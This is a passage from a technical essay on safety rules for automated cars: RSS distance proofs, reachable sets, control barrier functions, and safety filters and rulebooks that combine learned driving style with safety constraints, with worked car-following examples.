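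The proof that a car driving this way never hits the car in front has two steps. The first shows that it avoids a collision in a single emergency. Because *b* is smaller than *B*, the car in front loses speed faster. If the two speeds are ever equal, the car in front is slower from then on, and the gap shrinks until both cars have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest at either the beginning or the end. It is positive at the beginning, and the formula guarantees that it is still positive at the end.

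The second step extends this to a whole journey by induction. Suppose the gap is safe at some moment. A collision can't happen until the situation becomes dangerous, and at that moment the gap is exactly *d*. The proper response then begins, and by the first step it leads either to a safe gap or to a standstill without a collision. After a standstill, the car moves off only when the gap is safe. In both cases the gap is safe again, and the same argument applies from there.

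Hasuo noted that people had proved such rules only on paper, where mistakes are easy to make, and recommended interactive proof software such as KeYmaera X. A year later, Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, used it to check the following-distance rule by machine. Their proof relies on showing that, throughout the drive, the car behind, braking at *b*, would stop no farther along the road than the car in front, braking at *B*.

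### What the proof assumes

Koopman and colleagues examined the physics behind the formula and collected ways it can fail. Intel, then Mobileye's owner, supported their project. Most of the failures in this table come from their analysis.

| Assumption | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| The gap is safe to begin with | Another car cuts in close ahead, or the car in front swerves to reveal a much slower one |
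| The car in front brakes no harder than *B* | It has better tyres or brakes than expected, or it hits a fallen boulder |
| The car in front does not move backwards | It slides back down an icy hill |
| The car behind responds within ρ and accelerates no harder than *a* until then | Its sensing or computing takes longer than usual |
| The car behind keeps braking at *b* or harder | Its brakes are worn, wet or hot, the road is icy or steep, or a bend uses up some of the tyres' grip |
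| *b* is smaller than *B* | The car behind has the better brakes |
| The measured distance and speeds are correct | The sensors produce a run of bad readings |

The sixth assumption is easy to overlook because better brakes sound like an advantage. Suppose both cars travel at 15 m/s, and the car behind can brake at 8 m/s² but the car in front only at 4 m/s². The formula gives a safe distance of zero, because the car behind would stop well short of where the front car stops. But the car behind gains 1.9 m before it has slowed to the front car's speed, so if the gap is any smaller than that, the two collide while both are still moving. Koopman and colleagues added a correction for this case.

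Grip has a far larger effect. For two cars at 25 m/s with a half-second response, their calculations give a distance of about 40 m when both have good grip and 695 m when only the rear car is on ice. A 695 m gap would be impractical on a dry road, so the rule has to include an assumption about the road surface.

Strauss and Mitsch address part of this problem with a monitor, a formula derived from the proved model that a computer can evaluate while the car drives. The monitor detects when the measured motion no longer fits the model, which means the proof no longer applies.

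Each of these assumptions requires somebody to decide which events the car may ignore, and the relocation claim applies to those decisions.

### Beside, across and out of sight

Following distance is the easy case, because both cars move along one line and one is plainly behind. Sideways distance has a similar formula, in which the two cars steer towards each other for ρ seconds and then straighten up. The safe distance is the sideways room they use up, plus a margin μ. The margin is needed because no driver holds sideways speed at exactly zero. With a sideways acceleration of 0.2 m/s², sideways braking of 0.8 m/s² and a half-second response (again illustrative), two cars holding their lanes need μ plus 6 cm. If one drifts towards the other at 0.5 m/s, they need μ plus 53 cm.

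RSS defines a car's sideways position as a fraction of the lane's width, because a car that keeps to the edge of a widening lane moves away from the lane's centre without making any manoeuvre.

Two cars can collide only if they are too close both lengthwise and sideways, and the duty to respond depends on which distance became unsafe last. If a car in the next lane is 10 m ahead, the lengthwise distance is already unsafe, and only the sideways distance keeps the two cars safe. If that car cuts in, the sideways distance becomes unsafe last, so the proper response is to stop moving sideways. The car behind is already holding its lane and has nothing to correct. If the other car keeps coming, the fifth rule requires the car behind to brake or swerve, provided it can do so without endangering anyone else.

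Right-of-way rules depend on more than distances. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give each route through a junction a priority, which a green light raises. Right of way is still "given, not taken", meaning that a car with a green light may not hit another that is stuck in the junction.

Wang and colleagues worked out conditions for junctions without lights. Where two routes cross, a car without priority is safe as long as at least one of three things is true:

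- It can still stop before the area where the routes overlap.
- The car with priority is far enough away to stop with gentle braking.
- The car without priority will have left the area before the other could arrive, even at full acceleration.

The conditions also depend on the rest of the scene. If a car ahead might stop just beyond the junction, a car behind it can't guarantee that it will clear the junction. If there is a zebra crossing soon after the junction, the car must enter the junction slowly enough to stop again at the crossing.

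Merging needs another condition, because a car that joins a road never leaves the shared area. In *eRSS-RAMP*, Lin, Javanmardi and colleagues (2024) object that the original paper orders the cars on two merging routes only in broad terms and doesn't work out the distances and responses for a highway merge. The original paper gives general definitions of both, but Lin and colleagues still had to write their own for each kind of merge.

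Limited visibility is harder still, because the rule has to cover cars the planner has not detected. Suppose a building hides part of the main road at a junction. If the planner assumes a hidden car could be approaching at any speed, it can never pull out. RSS therefore lets it assume hidden cars stay below a certain speed, which depends on the place and on who has priority. This is the same kind of exemption as the one for a stopped car hidden behind the car in front.

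Wang and colleagues use a method that takes into account what the sensors saw earlier. If a stretch of road was empty a moment ago, a fast car can't have reached its far end yet. At badly obstructed junctions, the car still can't see enough to go, so it gets stuck. They then let it creep forward at about 1 m/s, into the shared area if necessary, and say they regard this as RSS-safe. That may well be sensible, but it is a judgment about what traffic requires rather than a consequence of the distance formula.

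### Reachable sets

A reachable set contains every position that another road user could occupy at a given time. Engineers compute it from the road user's current state and the limits on how hard it can brake, accelerate and turn. The safety envelope consists of the trajectories that stay out of all these sets.

The range of positions another car could reach soon covers the road ahead. In the car-following scene, suppose the car in front is 15 m ahead and can brake at 8 m/s² and accelerate at 2 m/s². After one second it will be between 26 and 31 m from where the car behind is now, after two seconds between 29 and 49 m, and after three between 29 and 69 m.

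In *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*, Althoff and Dolan (2014) state that the vehicle is safe, with respect to the modelled behaviours and uncertainties, if the area it occupies never overlaps with the area occupied by any other road user. The proof of this guarantee covers any manoeuvre in the model, so nobody has to write a separate rule for each scene, but it doesn't cover anything outside the model.

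Applying traffic law makes the sets smaller. Koschi and Althoff (2020), in *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants Considering Occlusions and Traffic Rules*, keep only the behaviours that formalised traffic rules allow, and they include road users who may be hidden. The simplest way to apply such rules is to delete the positions that break them. *Fully Automated Verification of Linear Time-Invariant Systems against Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) also deletes states from which a violation is unavoidable. The remaining region still contains every legal behaviour and leaves the planner more room to drive.

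With the smaller sets, a planner can also guarantee only that its vehicle won't be at fault in a collision, not that it won't collide, as *Comprehensive Reactive Safety* (2022) points out. *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* calls this property legal safety. CommonRoad's prediction tool *SPOT* offers a partial remedy. As soon as it detects that a road user has broken a rule, it stops assuming that the user obeys that rule, which enlarges the user's set. This helps with a driver who is already speeding, but a first violation can still fall outside the predicted set. *Comprehensive Reactive Safety* adds that the rules in use had mostly covered driving direction and safe distance, and were poorly suited to the complexity of real traffic.

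The sets of positions that other road users could occupy keep growing over time, so planners check a trajectory only until it reaches a state that is safe indefinitely. For *SanDRA* (2025), a planner that uses a language model for its decisions, one such state on a highway is following the car ahead under a cruise controller that has been separately proven safe. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) raises the question of whether the car should plan to reach its safe state quickly or comfortably. A comfortable stop takes longer, so the sets have more time to grow and the car drives more cautiously.

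The planned braking rate determines whether the car passes the safety check in the car-following scene. With a 15 m gap, a car that plans to brake at 8 m/s² after half a second stops within 21.6 m, short of the 29 m where the car in front could come to rest. At 4 m/s², it needs 35.6 m and fails the check. Engineers who use reachable sets still have to choose a braking rate, as they do when they set *b* in RSS.

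### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function, *h*, gives each state of the vehicle a number that is positive inside the envelope, zero at its edge and negative outside. To stay inside, the vehicle must keep *h* from falling below zero. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, set out the standard condition on its rate of change:

dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

Here α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0, for example a constant times *h*. *h* may fall quickly when the vehicle is far inside the envelope, but only more slowly as the vehicle nears the edge, and at the edge it must not fall. *h* is a control barrier function only if every state has at least one available control that satisfies the condition.

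For car-following, Ames and colleagues use *h* = *D* − τ*v*, where *D* is the gap, τ is the minimum time gap and *v* is the speed of the car behind. With τ = 2 s, α(*h*) = 0.5*h* and both cars at 15 m/s, a gap of 40 m gives *h* = 10, and the car behind may accelerate at up to 2.5 m/s². At 30 m, *h* is zero and it may not accelerate. At the demonstrators' gap of 15 m, *h* is −15 and it must brake at 3.75 m/s² or harder.

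The theorem guarantees that the vehicle stays inside the envelope if its controller always meets the condition and has an output that does not jump. If noise or a modelling error pushes the vehicle out, meeting the same condition brings it back. This is an advantage over a list of forbidden states, which gives no direction for recovery.

The theorem assumes that the equations of motion are right and that the brakes can deliver what the condition requires. The second assumption can easily fail. If the gap is 30 m and the car in front has slowed to 5 m/s, the condition requires braking at 5 m/s². A car limited to 4 m/s² can't brake that hard, so for that car this *h* is not a valid barrier function. Ames and colleagues describe a solution in which the designer chooses an evasive manoeuvre in advance, such as hard braking, and counts a state as safe only if the vehicle would stay within the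 allowed states throughout that manoeuvre. The RSS distance is similar in that it already includes the whole stop.

### Collisions, traffic law and the meaning of "safe"

All these envelopes concern collisions, but traffic law also forbids actions that cause no collision. A car that rolls through a stop sign at an empty junction breaks the law without creating a dangerous situation in the RSS sense. In RSS, a red light only gives other routes priority, so the formulas don't require the car to stop when no other road user could be there. An engineer who wants the car to stop has to add a separate rule.

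In a rule layer, traffic law therefore both restricts what the automated car may do and narrows what it predicts other road users will do. *SanDRA* checks traffic rules against the most likely trajectories of other vehicles and checks for collisions against their full reachable sets. If a predicted trajectory is wrong, the car may break a traffic rule, but the collision check is unaffected.

In RSS, a car is "safe" if it does not cause accidents, though it may still be involved in one. A car in the middle lane of a busy highway can't escape if the cars beside it swerve into it, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues remark that the only way to rule that out is to stay in the parking lot. When two cars that can see each other collide, at least one has failed to respond properly and is responsible.

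When one car hides another, there may be no one to blame for a crash. Suppose the car in front swerves at the last moment around a stopped car, and the car behind hits the stopped car. It was fair to assume that the car in front was keeping a safe distance. The car that swerved broke the rules by following too closely, but it hit nothing. RSS rules out such crashes only if every road user follows it.

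Driving that follows the safety rules can still be unpleasant. In Strauss and Mitsch's version of the rules, a car at a safe distance may choose any acceleration between its hardest braking and its hardest acceleration, so it could alternate between the two for the whole trip without breaking a rule.

In a less extreme example from junctions, Wang and colleagues note that a car can leave a crossing at the instant another could arrive and still be safe. They required half a second of clearance because the other driver might feel endangered, and 81.4% of drivers exceeded that margin in 4,057 recorded crossings. Human habits made this rule stricter than collision avoidance alone required.

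## Joining the learned cost to the rules

A safety envelope only sorts trajectories into acceptable and unacceptable ones, so the planner also needs a way to combine the envelope with the style cost. Engineers have built several methods, which differ in how much of the learned style they preserve after a safety intervention and in what the car does when no trajectory is acceptable.

Two moments in the car-following scene show the differences. In the approach, the automated car is 40 m behind the car in front, both travel at 15 m/s, and the learned part proposes reducing the gap to 15 m. In the cut-in, another car has just moved in 15 m ahead at the same speed, and the learned part proposes keeping that gap.

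### Filtering the candidates before scoring them

DriveIRL, the planner that Motional tested in Las Vegas, applies its rules before its style cost:

1. Generate a batch of candidate trajectories.
2. Run the safety check on each candidate and delete those that fail.
3. Score the remaining candidates with the style cost and drive the best one.

For the safety check, Phan-Minh and colleagues assume all other vehicles brake at 3.5 m/s². The car follows the candidate for one second and then brakes at 2.5 m/s², with jerk limited to 3.5 m/s³ so the braking builds up gradually. The candidate passes if the gap to the vehicle ahead never falls below 1.5 m.

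If two cars are travelling at a steady 15 m/s, the car behind needs 65.3 m to stop: 15 m in the first second, 10.5 m while its braking builds up and 39.8 m in the rest of the stop. The car in front stops in 32.1 m. The required gap is the difference of 33.2 m plus the 1.5 m margin, or about 35 m.

In the approach, the car can therefore close the gap to 35 m but no further. After the cut-in, holding a steady speed and braking gently both fail the check. Only candidates that brake at about 2.4 m/s² or harder pass, and the style cost chooses among them. The method's main attraction is that the learned ranking still applies during an intervention, so the car can take the most natural of the safe options. The extra computing is small, because each check is simple arithmetic and the deleted candidates don't need a score.

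Sometimes every candidate fails. For example, if the car that cuts in is travelling at only 5 m/s and the gap is under about 27 m, even DriveIRL's hardest-braking candidate, which brakes at 5 m/s², fails. Phan-Minh and colleagues do not specify what the planner does in that case. In their road trials, a safety driver could take over.

### An assumption hidden in the filter

A required gap of 35 m is more than twice the gap the human drivers kept, and about 9 m longer than the RSS distance calculated for the same scene. It looks cautious, but DriveIRL's filter assumes that the car in front can brake at 3.5 m/s², while the RSS calculation assumed 8 m/s².

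If the car in front brakes at 8 m/s², it stops in 14 m instead of 32 m. A car that started 35 m behind and braked at only 2.5 m/s², the rate the filter assumes, would hit it at about 33 km/h. To avoid contact, the following car must brake at about 3.3 m/s² after the first second, or at about 4.7 m/s² if the jerk limit still applies. Most cars can brake that hard on a dry road, but the filter approved the gap on the basis that 2.5 m/s² would be enough. If the check had used 8 m/s² for the car in front, the required gap would have been 53 m.

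Assuming that the car itself brakes gently lengthens the required gap, while assuming that other cars brake gently shortens it, so the two assumptions partly cancel. Changing only one can be dangerous. Suppose passengers complain that the car hangs back, and an engineer raises the car's own assumed braking from 2.5 to 4 m/s², which is well within its ability. The required gap drops to 21 m. If the car in front then brakes at 8 m/s², the car behind has about 20 m left after the first second. With jerk limited to 3.5 m/s³, it needs 29 m to stop, however hard it eventually brakes. The relocation claim predicts this kind of error, because the learned cost has not changed and the mistake is in the braking value assumed for other drivers.

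### DriveIRL with and without its filter

Phan-Minh and colleagues ran the finished planner on 3,000 test scenarios, once with the filter and once without it.

| Score | With filter | Without filter |
|---|---|---|
| Collision (lower is better) | 0.001 | 0.003 |
| Tailgating (lower is better) | 0.006 | 0.017 |
| Comfort | 0.815 | 0.830 |
| Progress | 0.971 | 0.986 |

The collision scores correspond to about three crashes with the filter and about nine without it, a difference that could be partly luck. The tailgating scores correspond to about 18 scenarios with the filter and about 51 without it, which is much harder to attribute to chance. The filter also lowered the comfort and progress scores by 0.015 each. It did not make the driving less human by the team's distance measure, as the filtered car stayed slightly closer to the human driver's path on average.

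The version without the filter had still learned from targets that the filter had cleaned, so in that respect these figures understate the contribution of the rules. But they also favor the filter, because its minimum gap of 1.5 m is also the threshold for the tailgating score. The test therefore partly measures whether the filter enforces its own rule. The collision score counts only crashes into a vehicle ahead, since the replayed traffic cannot react when the car slows down. It would not penalize a filter that caused rear-end crashes by braking too sharply.

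The road trials were too short to establish that the filter helped. Without it, the car drove itself for 8.8 miles of an 11-mile route. The safety driver took over in areas where the trial required it, and twice more because the car behaved badly. With the filter, the car drove itself for 6.9 of 8.5 miles, and the driver took over only in the required areas. But even at the unfiltered rate, a 6.9-mile drive would have no takeovers for bad behavior about one time in five. Video clips from the team's road testing also show the driver taking over because the planner handled a sharp cut-in badly.

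### Checking one plan and falling back

A planner that outputs a single trajectory leaves nothing to filter, so the rule layer has to supply the alternatives:

1. Take the trajectory that the learned planner proposes.
2. Run the safety check on it.
3. If it passes, drive it. If it fails, drive the nearest fallback trajectory that passes.

SafetyNet, a hybrid planner tested in San Francisco, uses this method. The method works with any learned planner, including planners trained by behaviour cloning, and usually needs only one check.

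The fallback nearest to the learned plan in metres can still feel quite different, and no style cost ranks the fallbacks. Switching between the learned plan and a fallback can also be uncomfortable. If the check is the RSS distance of 25.7 m, the learned plan fails after the cut-in and the car brakes at 4 m/s² until the gap is safe. The learned plan then passes again, the car closes up, the plan fails, and the car brakes once more. Designers can soften this cycle by requiring some extra distance before the learned planner resumes control, but that adds another parameter to choose.

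Another option is to correct the learned plan. In *Hybrid Imitation-Learning Motion Planner for Urban Driving*, Gariboldi, Corno and Jin (2024) pass the output of a small imitation network to an optimiser, which moves the path away from obstacles and road edges. In their simulations, the network's own path often crossed the lane boundary and the corrected path did not. The corrected path still swung wide in bends as a human driver would, and its jerk stayed low where a conventional optimiser produced a sharp peak. The correction therefore kept some of the learned style, although the evidence is a few plotted examples.

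When the optimiser finds no collision-free path, the planner reuses the trajectory from the previous cycle. That is reasonable if the optimiser has merely failed to find a solution, but it is a poor response to a cut-in, because the old trajectory was planned for a clear road. As another safeguard, a rule-based component compares 15 simple paths before the network runs, and substitutes maximum braking if even the best one leads to an at-fault collision within two seconds.

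Gariboldi and colleagues also tested the system in real traffic on a six-seat shuttle with a top speed of 30 km/h, and found it most stable below 15 km/h. At 15 km/h, a vehicle braking at 4 m/s² stops in just over 2 m, so the trial provides little evidence about following at 54 km/h.

### Changing the command as little as possible

A safety filter can also work on the command that goes to the brakes, throttle and steering. It solves a small optimisation problem many times a second:

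minimise ‖u − u_learned‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

Here *u* is the command, and the constraint is the barrier condition introduced earlier for a control barrier function *h*. The procedure is short:

1. Compute the learned command.
2. If it meets the barrier condition, apply it unchanged.
3. If not, apply the closest command that does.

With one constraint, the filter's output has an exact formula that a computer can evaluate almost instantly. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (Chen, Mestres and colleagues, 2026) defines η as the amount by which the learned command satisfies the constraint. If η is negative, the filter adds a correction proportional to the shortfall.

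In the car-following scene, take the earlier barrier function *h* = *D* − 2*v*, which requires a two-second gap, with α(*h*) = 0.5*h*. The only command is acceleration, so the filter reduces to an upper limit:

u ≤ (v_f − v + 0.5h)/2

During the approach, the limit tightens as the gap shrinks, and the car settles 30 m behind the one in front. After the cut-in, the car brakes at the 3.75 m/s² calculated earlier, then eases off, reaching its lowest speed of about 12.2 m/s after two seconds. The gap is 24 m after four seconds and nearly 29 m after eight. This is much smoother than switching between two plans. But the filter controls the whole recovery, because the learned part keeps proposing a shorter gap and the limit overrides it.

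With more than one command, the closest safe choice depends on how distance is measured. Suppose the learned command is to do nothing, and the rule requires that braking (in m/s²) plus twice the steering (in degrees) be at least 2. If the squared distance weights the two numbers equally, the closest safe command brakes at 0.4 m/s² and steers 0.8°. If the engineer weights steering ten times as heavily, it brakes at 1.43 m/s² and steers 0.29°. Both commands are safe, but passengers would feel the first as a swerve and the second as braking.

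Lin and Xu (2026), in *Curvature-Guided Safety Filters*, object that plain distance ignores how a correction affects later performance. They weight the distance by the curvature of the learned value function, which estimates the total future reward of each action, so changes that would lose a lot of future reward count as larger. If the value function is quadratic, this gives the best safe action, and in other cases they prove a limit on the loss. The same idea could make the correction reflect a learned driving style, though they tested it on a simulated quadrotor. In the car-following scene, the weights would change nothing because there is only one command.

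Sometimes the brakes are too weak for any command to meet the condition, so the optimisation problem has no solution. The designer has to add a rule for that case, usually to brake as hard as possible, and the guarantee no longer applies.

### Resting points and oscillations

A barrier condition keeps the car inside the envelope but does not ensure that it makes progress towards its goal. Suppose a learned controller steers straight towards a goal and a parked van is directly in its path. Steering left and steering right are equally large changes, so the closest safe command may be to slow to a halt. The car then stays behind the van, at a resting point that the learned controller alone did not have.

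Chen and colleagues studied such points in simulations of a dot that moves exactly as commanded. With a single round obstacle and a simple linear controller, at least one unwanted resting point is unavoidable. At best, that point is unstable, and the dot leaves it at the slightest disturbance. They trained the controller together with the filter's weights and rate α, and left the envelope unchanged. In a course with five obstacles, the original controller had three stable resting points, and many trajectories ended at one of them. After training, only unstable resting points remained, and every trajectory they sampled reached the goal.

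A filtered system can also fail by never coming to rest. *Regions of Attraction of CBF-Based Safety Filters for Stable Planar Linear Systems* (Kiss, Mestres and colleagues, 2026) analyses one of the simplest cases, with two state variables, one straight safety boundary and a controller that always brings the system to its target when there is no filter. Even in this case, the filter can make the system oscillate or drift away without limit, while still keeping it from crossing the boundary.

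The outcome depends on how the system moves along the boundary, which the barrier condition does not restrict. In the favourable case, the system returns to the target from every starting point, whatever the value of α. In the unfavourable case, a resting point appears on the boundary and the system returns from only some starting points. In an example with light damping, Kiss and colleagues found a critical α of about 0.30. Below this value, a closed loop surrounds the target. The system returns to the target if it starts inside the loop, circles forever if it starts on it, and escapes if it starts outside. Above the critical value, the loop disappears, but the system still does not return from some starting points.

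Safety filters of this kind are widely used, and *Dynamical Properties of Safety Filters for Linear Systems* (2026) lists adaptive cruise control among the applications. These results do not mean that every filtered car will weave or get stuck, since the car-following example above settles smoothly. But they do mean that a proof that the car stays inside the envelope does not rule out the car being stranded behind a van, even if neither the learned part nor the rule is faulty on its own.

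### Keeping a backup manoeuvre available

Instead of restricting each command, the rule layer can let the learned planner act for as long as a safe way out remains:

1. Simulate the learned planner for a short time, followed by a backup manoeuvre such as braking to a stop.
2. If the simulation stays inside the envelope and ends in a state that the car can keep safe indefinitely, let the learned planner act.
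3. Otherwise, carry out the backup manoeuvre.

*Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compares three versions of this idea. Model predictive shielding checks only whether switching to the backup at the next update would work. The gatekeeper method tries many switching times and keeps the latest one that works. A backup barrier filter uses the simulated manoeuvre to build a barrier condition, then adjusts the command as little as possible to meet that condition.

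The choice matters when the path for the backup manoeuvre is blocked but will soon be clear. In one test, a simulated car drove along an empty lane at 10 m/s. Its backup manoeuvre was to change to another empty lane, but a moving vehicle occupied the lane in between. The averages below come from five trials.

| Method | Time the original controller kept control | Computing time per decision |
|---|---|---|
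| Backup barrier filter | 60.8% | 27.9 ms |
| Model predictive shielding | 67.5% | 2.6 ms |
| Gatekeeper | 100% | 3.6 ms |

The car was in no danger in its own lane, but the first two methods in the table made it change lanes because they assessed safety using the backup manoeuvre and checked only the first moment of the original plan. In another test, a robot had to pass through a corridor while a faster obstacle moved along it, and only gatekeeper reached the goal. Kim and colleagues prove that gatekeeper accepts the original plan wherever model predictive shielding does. Its longer search requires more computing, though running the simulations in parallel removed most of the difference.

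Gatekeeper has no such advantage in the car-following scene. If the rule layer assumes that the car in front may brake hard at any moment, waiting longer before braking never helps.

In this scene, whether the learned 15 m gap passes also depends on the update interval, which the calculation treats as the whole reaction time. Suppose the backup is braking at 4 m/s² and the car in front brakes at 8 m/s². If the system updates every 0.1 seconds, the car needs a gap of 15.6 m, so the learned gap fails. If it updates every 0.05 seconds, as in the highway test, the car needs 14.8 m and the same gap passes. Once the simulated backup includes half a second for sensing and for the brakes to respond, the required gap rises to about 22 m. Kim and colleagues note more generally that all three methods depend on the accuracy of the model and the quality of the backup manoeuvre.

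The strength of the approach is that when a new plan is unsafe, the car still has the backup manoeuvre it verified a moment earlier, as long as the model is right. A cut-in can invalidate that check, because the verified manoeuvre did not allow for the new car. The rule layer then carries out the backup anyway, without a guarantee that it is safe. DriveIRL's filter uses the same idea when it checks that the car could follow a candidate for one second and then stop.

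### Filters that vary with the model's confidence

A strict safety filter intervenes early and slows a competent planner down, while a permissive one lets a poor planner come close to the safety limit. *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (Borquez and Fisac, 2026) makes the filter's strictness depend on how familiar the current situation is to the learned policy.

The tests were simulated races with small model cars. The filter limits how much of the remaining safety margin the car may use up in one step. The strict setting allows 8% and the permissive one 55%. A separate network, trained on the policy's own sensor readings, reconstructs the current reading. A large error indicates an unfamiliar situation, so the filter moves towards the strict setting. Each version drove 60 laps with the tyre grip assumed in the filter and 60 with much less grip. The filter received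 no information about this change.

| Version | Crashes, normal grip | Lap time, normal grip | Crashes, low grip | Lap time, low grip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 45 | 23.6 s | 60 | none finished |
| Strict | 0 | 31.4 s | 0 | 31.3 s |
| Permissive | 0 | 30.4 s | 10 | 31.9 s |
| Varying with confidence | 0 | 30.2 s | 0 | 30.8 s |

The varying filter was as safe as the strict one and at least as fast as the permissive one. But the network could not detect grip. Its confidence fell in sharp corners because the policy had not trained on them, and sharp corners also happened to be where low grip was dangerous. Borquez and Fisac state the condition that low confidence has to coincide with risk.

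Inherited habits are likely to violate that condition. If 70% of the demonstrations show a 15 m gap, tailgating counts as one of the most familiar situations, and the filter will be most permissive there. This does no harm while the filter's assumptions hold, because every setting is then safe. On an icy road the assumptions may not hold, and the extra margin would be missing where the habit is strongest.

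### Ranking the rules

All the methods so far treat a rule as something the car either obeys or breaks. But a car sometimes has to break a rule, for example by crossing a solid line to avoid an obstacle. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) describes this as choosing the "lesser evil". Censi, Slutsky and colleagues at the self-driving company nuTonomy developed a method for making such choices in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019).

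In a rulebook, each rule gives every trajectory a violation score, with zero for full compliance. A speed-limit rule might count the seconds spent above the limit. The rules are ranked by priority. In *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026), trajectory *x* is at least as good as *y* if, for every rule that *x* violates more, there is a higher-priority rule that *x* violates less. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) explains that two rules can also have equal rank or no ranking relative to each other.

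When the order is complete, the procedure is simple, and the style cost can go at the bottom:

1. Keep the candidates with the lowest violation of the most important rule.
2. Among those, keep the ones with the lowest violation of the next rule, and continue down the list.
3. If several candidates remain, choose the one with the lowest style cost.

This method always gives an answer. Censi and colleagues deliberately leave out the concept of an infeasible situation, since a car facing only bad outcomes must still pick one. For example, if the car can't avoid hitting a person, a rule that scores the energy of the impact makes it slow down as much as possible. The engineer has to decide such matters in advance, including whether the car should prefer a collision another driver causes to one it causes itself.

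Strict priority can be expensive in comfort. The three gaps from the style-cost example, scored against the RSS distance of 25.7 m, show why.

| Gap | Shortfall | Style cost |
|---|---|---|
| 15 m | 10.7 m | 0 |
| 25 m | 0.7 m | 1.03 |
| 35 m | 0 m | 2.64 |

The rulebook selects the 35 m gap. The 25 m gap is much more natural, but it is 0.7 m too short, and a lower style cost cannot offset the shortfall. The style cost affects the choice only when candidates tie exactly on the rules, which is rare unless several comply fully.

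Rounding creates more ties. If the planner rounds shortfalls down to whole metres, 25 m and 35 m both score zero, and the style cost chooses 25 m. Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026) use rounding for speed in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*. The usual way to respect strict priorities is to solve one optimisation problem per rule, so the work grows with the number of rules. A single number cannot in general represent a strict ranking of continuous scores, but it can if the scores are rounded. For instance, the planner can multiply the whole-metre shortfall by 16 and add a style score between 0 and 15. If the style score is five times the style cost, rounded, the three gaps get 160, 5 and 13. An ordinary optimiser can minimise that number, and style can never outweigh a whole metre of shortfall. The size of the rounding step is therefore a safety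 parameter.

Other designers give up strict priority to gain speed. In *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks*, Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026) sort nine families of rules into four tiers (safety, traffic law, comfort and efficiency) and penalize violations in each tier much more heavily than those in the tier below. Their research planner replans ten times a second. Planning took a median of 28 ms and a maximum of 104 ms, slightly over the 100 ms available. The planner also records how far it relaxed each rule, so an engineer can audit its decisions. On 150 recorded traffic scenarios, its average compliance with safety and traffic rules was almost the same as that of the human drivers, but it kept to the speed limit and the drivable road about two percentage points less often.

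These tiers are penalties, even for collision avoidance, so a large enough gain in comfort can still outweigh a small safety violation. Hajieghrary and colleagues put following distance in the lowest tier, below comfort. Like many human drivers, such a planner would tend to accept a short gap for a while after the cut-in rather than brake uncomfortably.

The order of the rules can therefore allow a habit even when every rule is correct, and that order may come from people's preferences. *ScenicRules* (2026) includes an algorithm that swaps the priorities of whole groups of rules until the rulebook agrees as closely as possible with human judgments of trajectories. One group contains rules that make traffic safer but can be broken without immediate danger, and a rule about following distance could easily belong there. If the human judges accept a one-second gap, the algorithm may rank comfort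 or progress above that group.

Censi and colleagues also suggest learning some priorities from data, along with values such as the clearance from obstacles, so that cars adapt to local driving culture. They argue that this can't compromise safety, even if the data are malicious, because the safety rules stay at the top. That is true of collisions the car can foresee. But a 15 m gap behind a car at a steady speed breaks no collision rule until the car in front brakes, so the safety rules prevent the car from learning to follow too closely only if following distance is among the rules that learning cannot change.

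## Setting the parameters of the rules

The RSS proof assumes the braking values *b* and *B* and does not establish whether they hold for real cars. If they are wrong, a rule layer can allow a following distance that is too short even though its formula is correct and its proof is machine-checked.

### Soundness and usefulness

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the values involves a trade-off between soundness and usefulness. A rule is sound if its assumptions hold on real roads, and useful if a car that obeys it can take part in traffic. The two conflict most clearly over *B*, because the car behind can't determine how hard the car in front can brake. A higher *B* covers more cars but lengthens every gap. In the limiting case, where the front car is assumed to stop instantly, the gaps are too long for normal traffic flow.

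In the car-following scene, this limiting case raises the required gap from 25.7 m to 39.75 m. If every car is 4.5 m long and keeps exactly the required gap, a lane carries about 1,220 cars an hour instead of 1,790. At 30 m/s the required gap is 135 m, and the lane carries about 770 cars an hour.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulation to set the parameter values, because these determine what drivers may assume about other road users. They would allow different values for wet, icy or snowy roads and for automated cars, which usually respond faster and brake more effectively than human drivers.

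### From 4 to 6 m/s²

The 25.7 m gap assumes that the automated car brakes at 4 m/s². If an engineer raises that value to 6 m/s² and changes nothing else, the car's braking distance falls from 32 m to 21.3 m, and the required gap falls to about 15.0 m, the gap the demonstrators kept. The rule layer then almost never needs to intervene in steady following, and the lane can carry about 2,770 cars an hour.

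The formula and the proof are unchanged, but the car must now be able to brake at 6 m/s² in every emergency.

The higher value, 6 m/s², is defensible. Most cars in good condition can brake that hard on a dry, level road, and an automated car starts braking without a human driver's delay. A human driver with the same brakes and a one-second response time would need 26 m, so a 15 m gap that is tailgating for a person can be safe for an automated car. If the engineer chose 6 m/s² after testing the brakes, the match with the demonstrators' habit is a coincidence.

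But the margin is small. On a road with a friction coefficient of 0.7, where the tyres can grip with 70% of the force that presses them onto the road, the car can brake at 6.9 m/s² on level ground. Down a 10% slope it can brake at only 5.9 m/s², and in a level bend with a radius of 60 m, cornering leaves about 5.75 m/s² for braking. If worn tyres or rain reduce braking to 5 m/s², the worst case from a 15 m gap ends in a collision at about 24 km/h.

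The higher value also makes interventions harsher, because a gap that is slightly too short now triggers braking at 6 m/s². In *Vision Zero*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2018) warn that strong automatic braking can cause a rear-end collision, and propose a version of RSS in which braking begins earlier and builds up gradually.

Two other parameters could produce the same 15 m gap.

| Parameter | Original value | Value for a 15 m gap | What must be true |
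|---|---|---|---|
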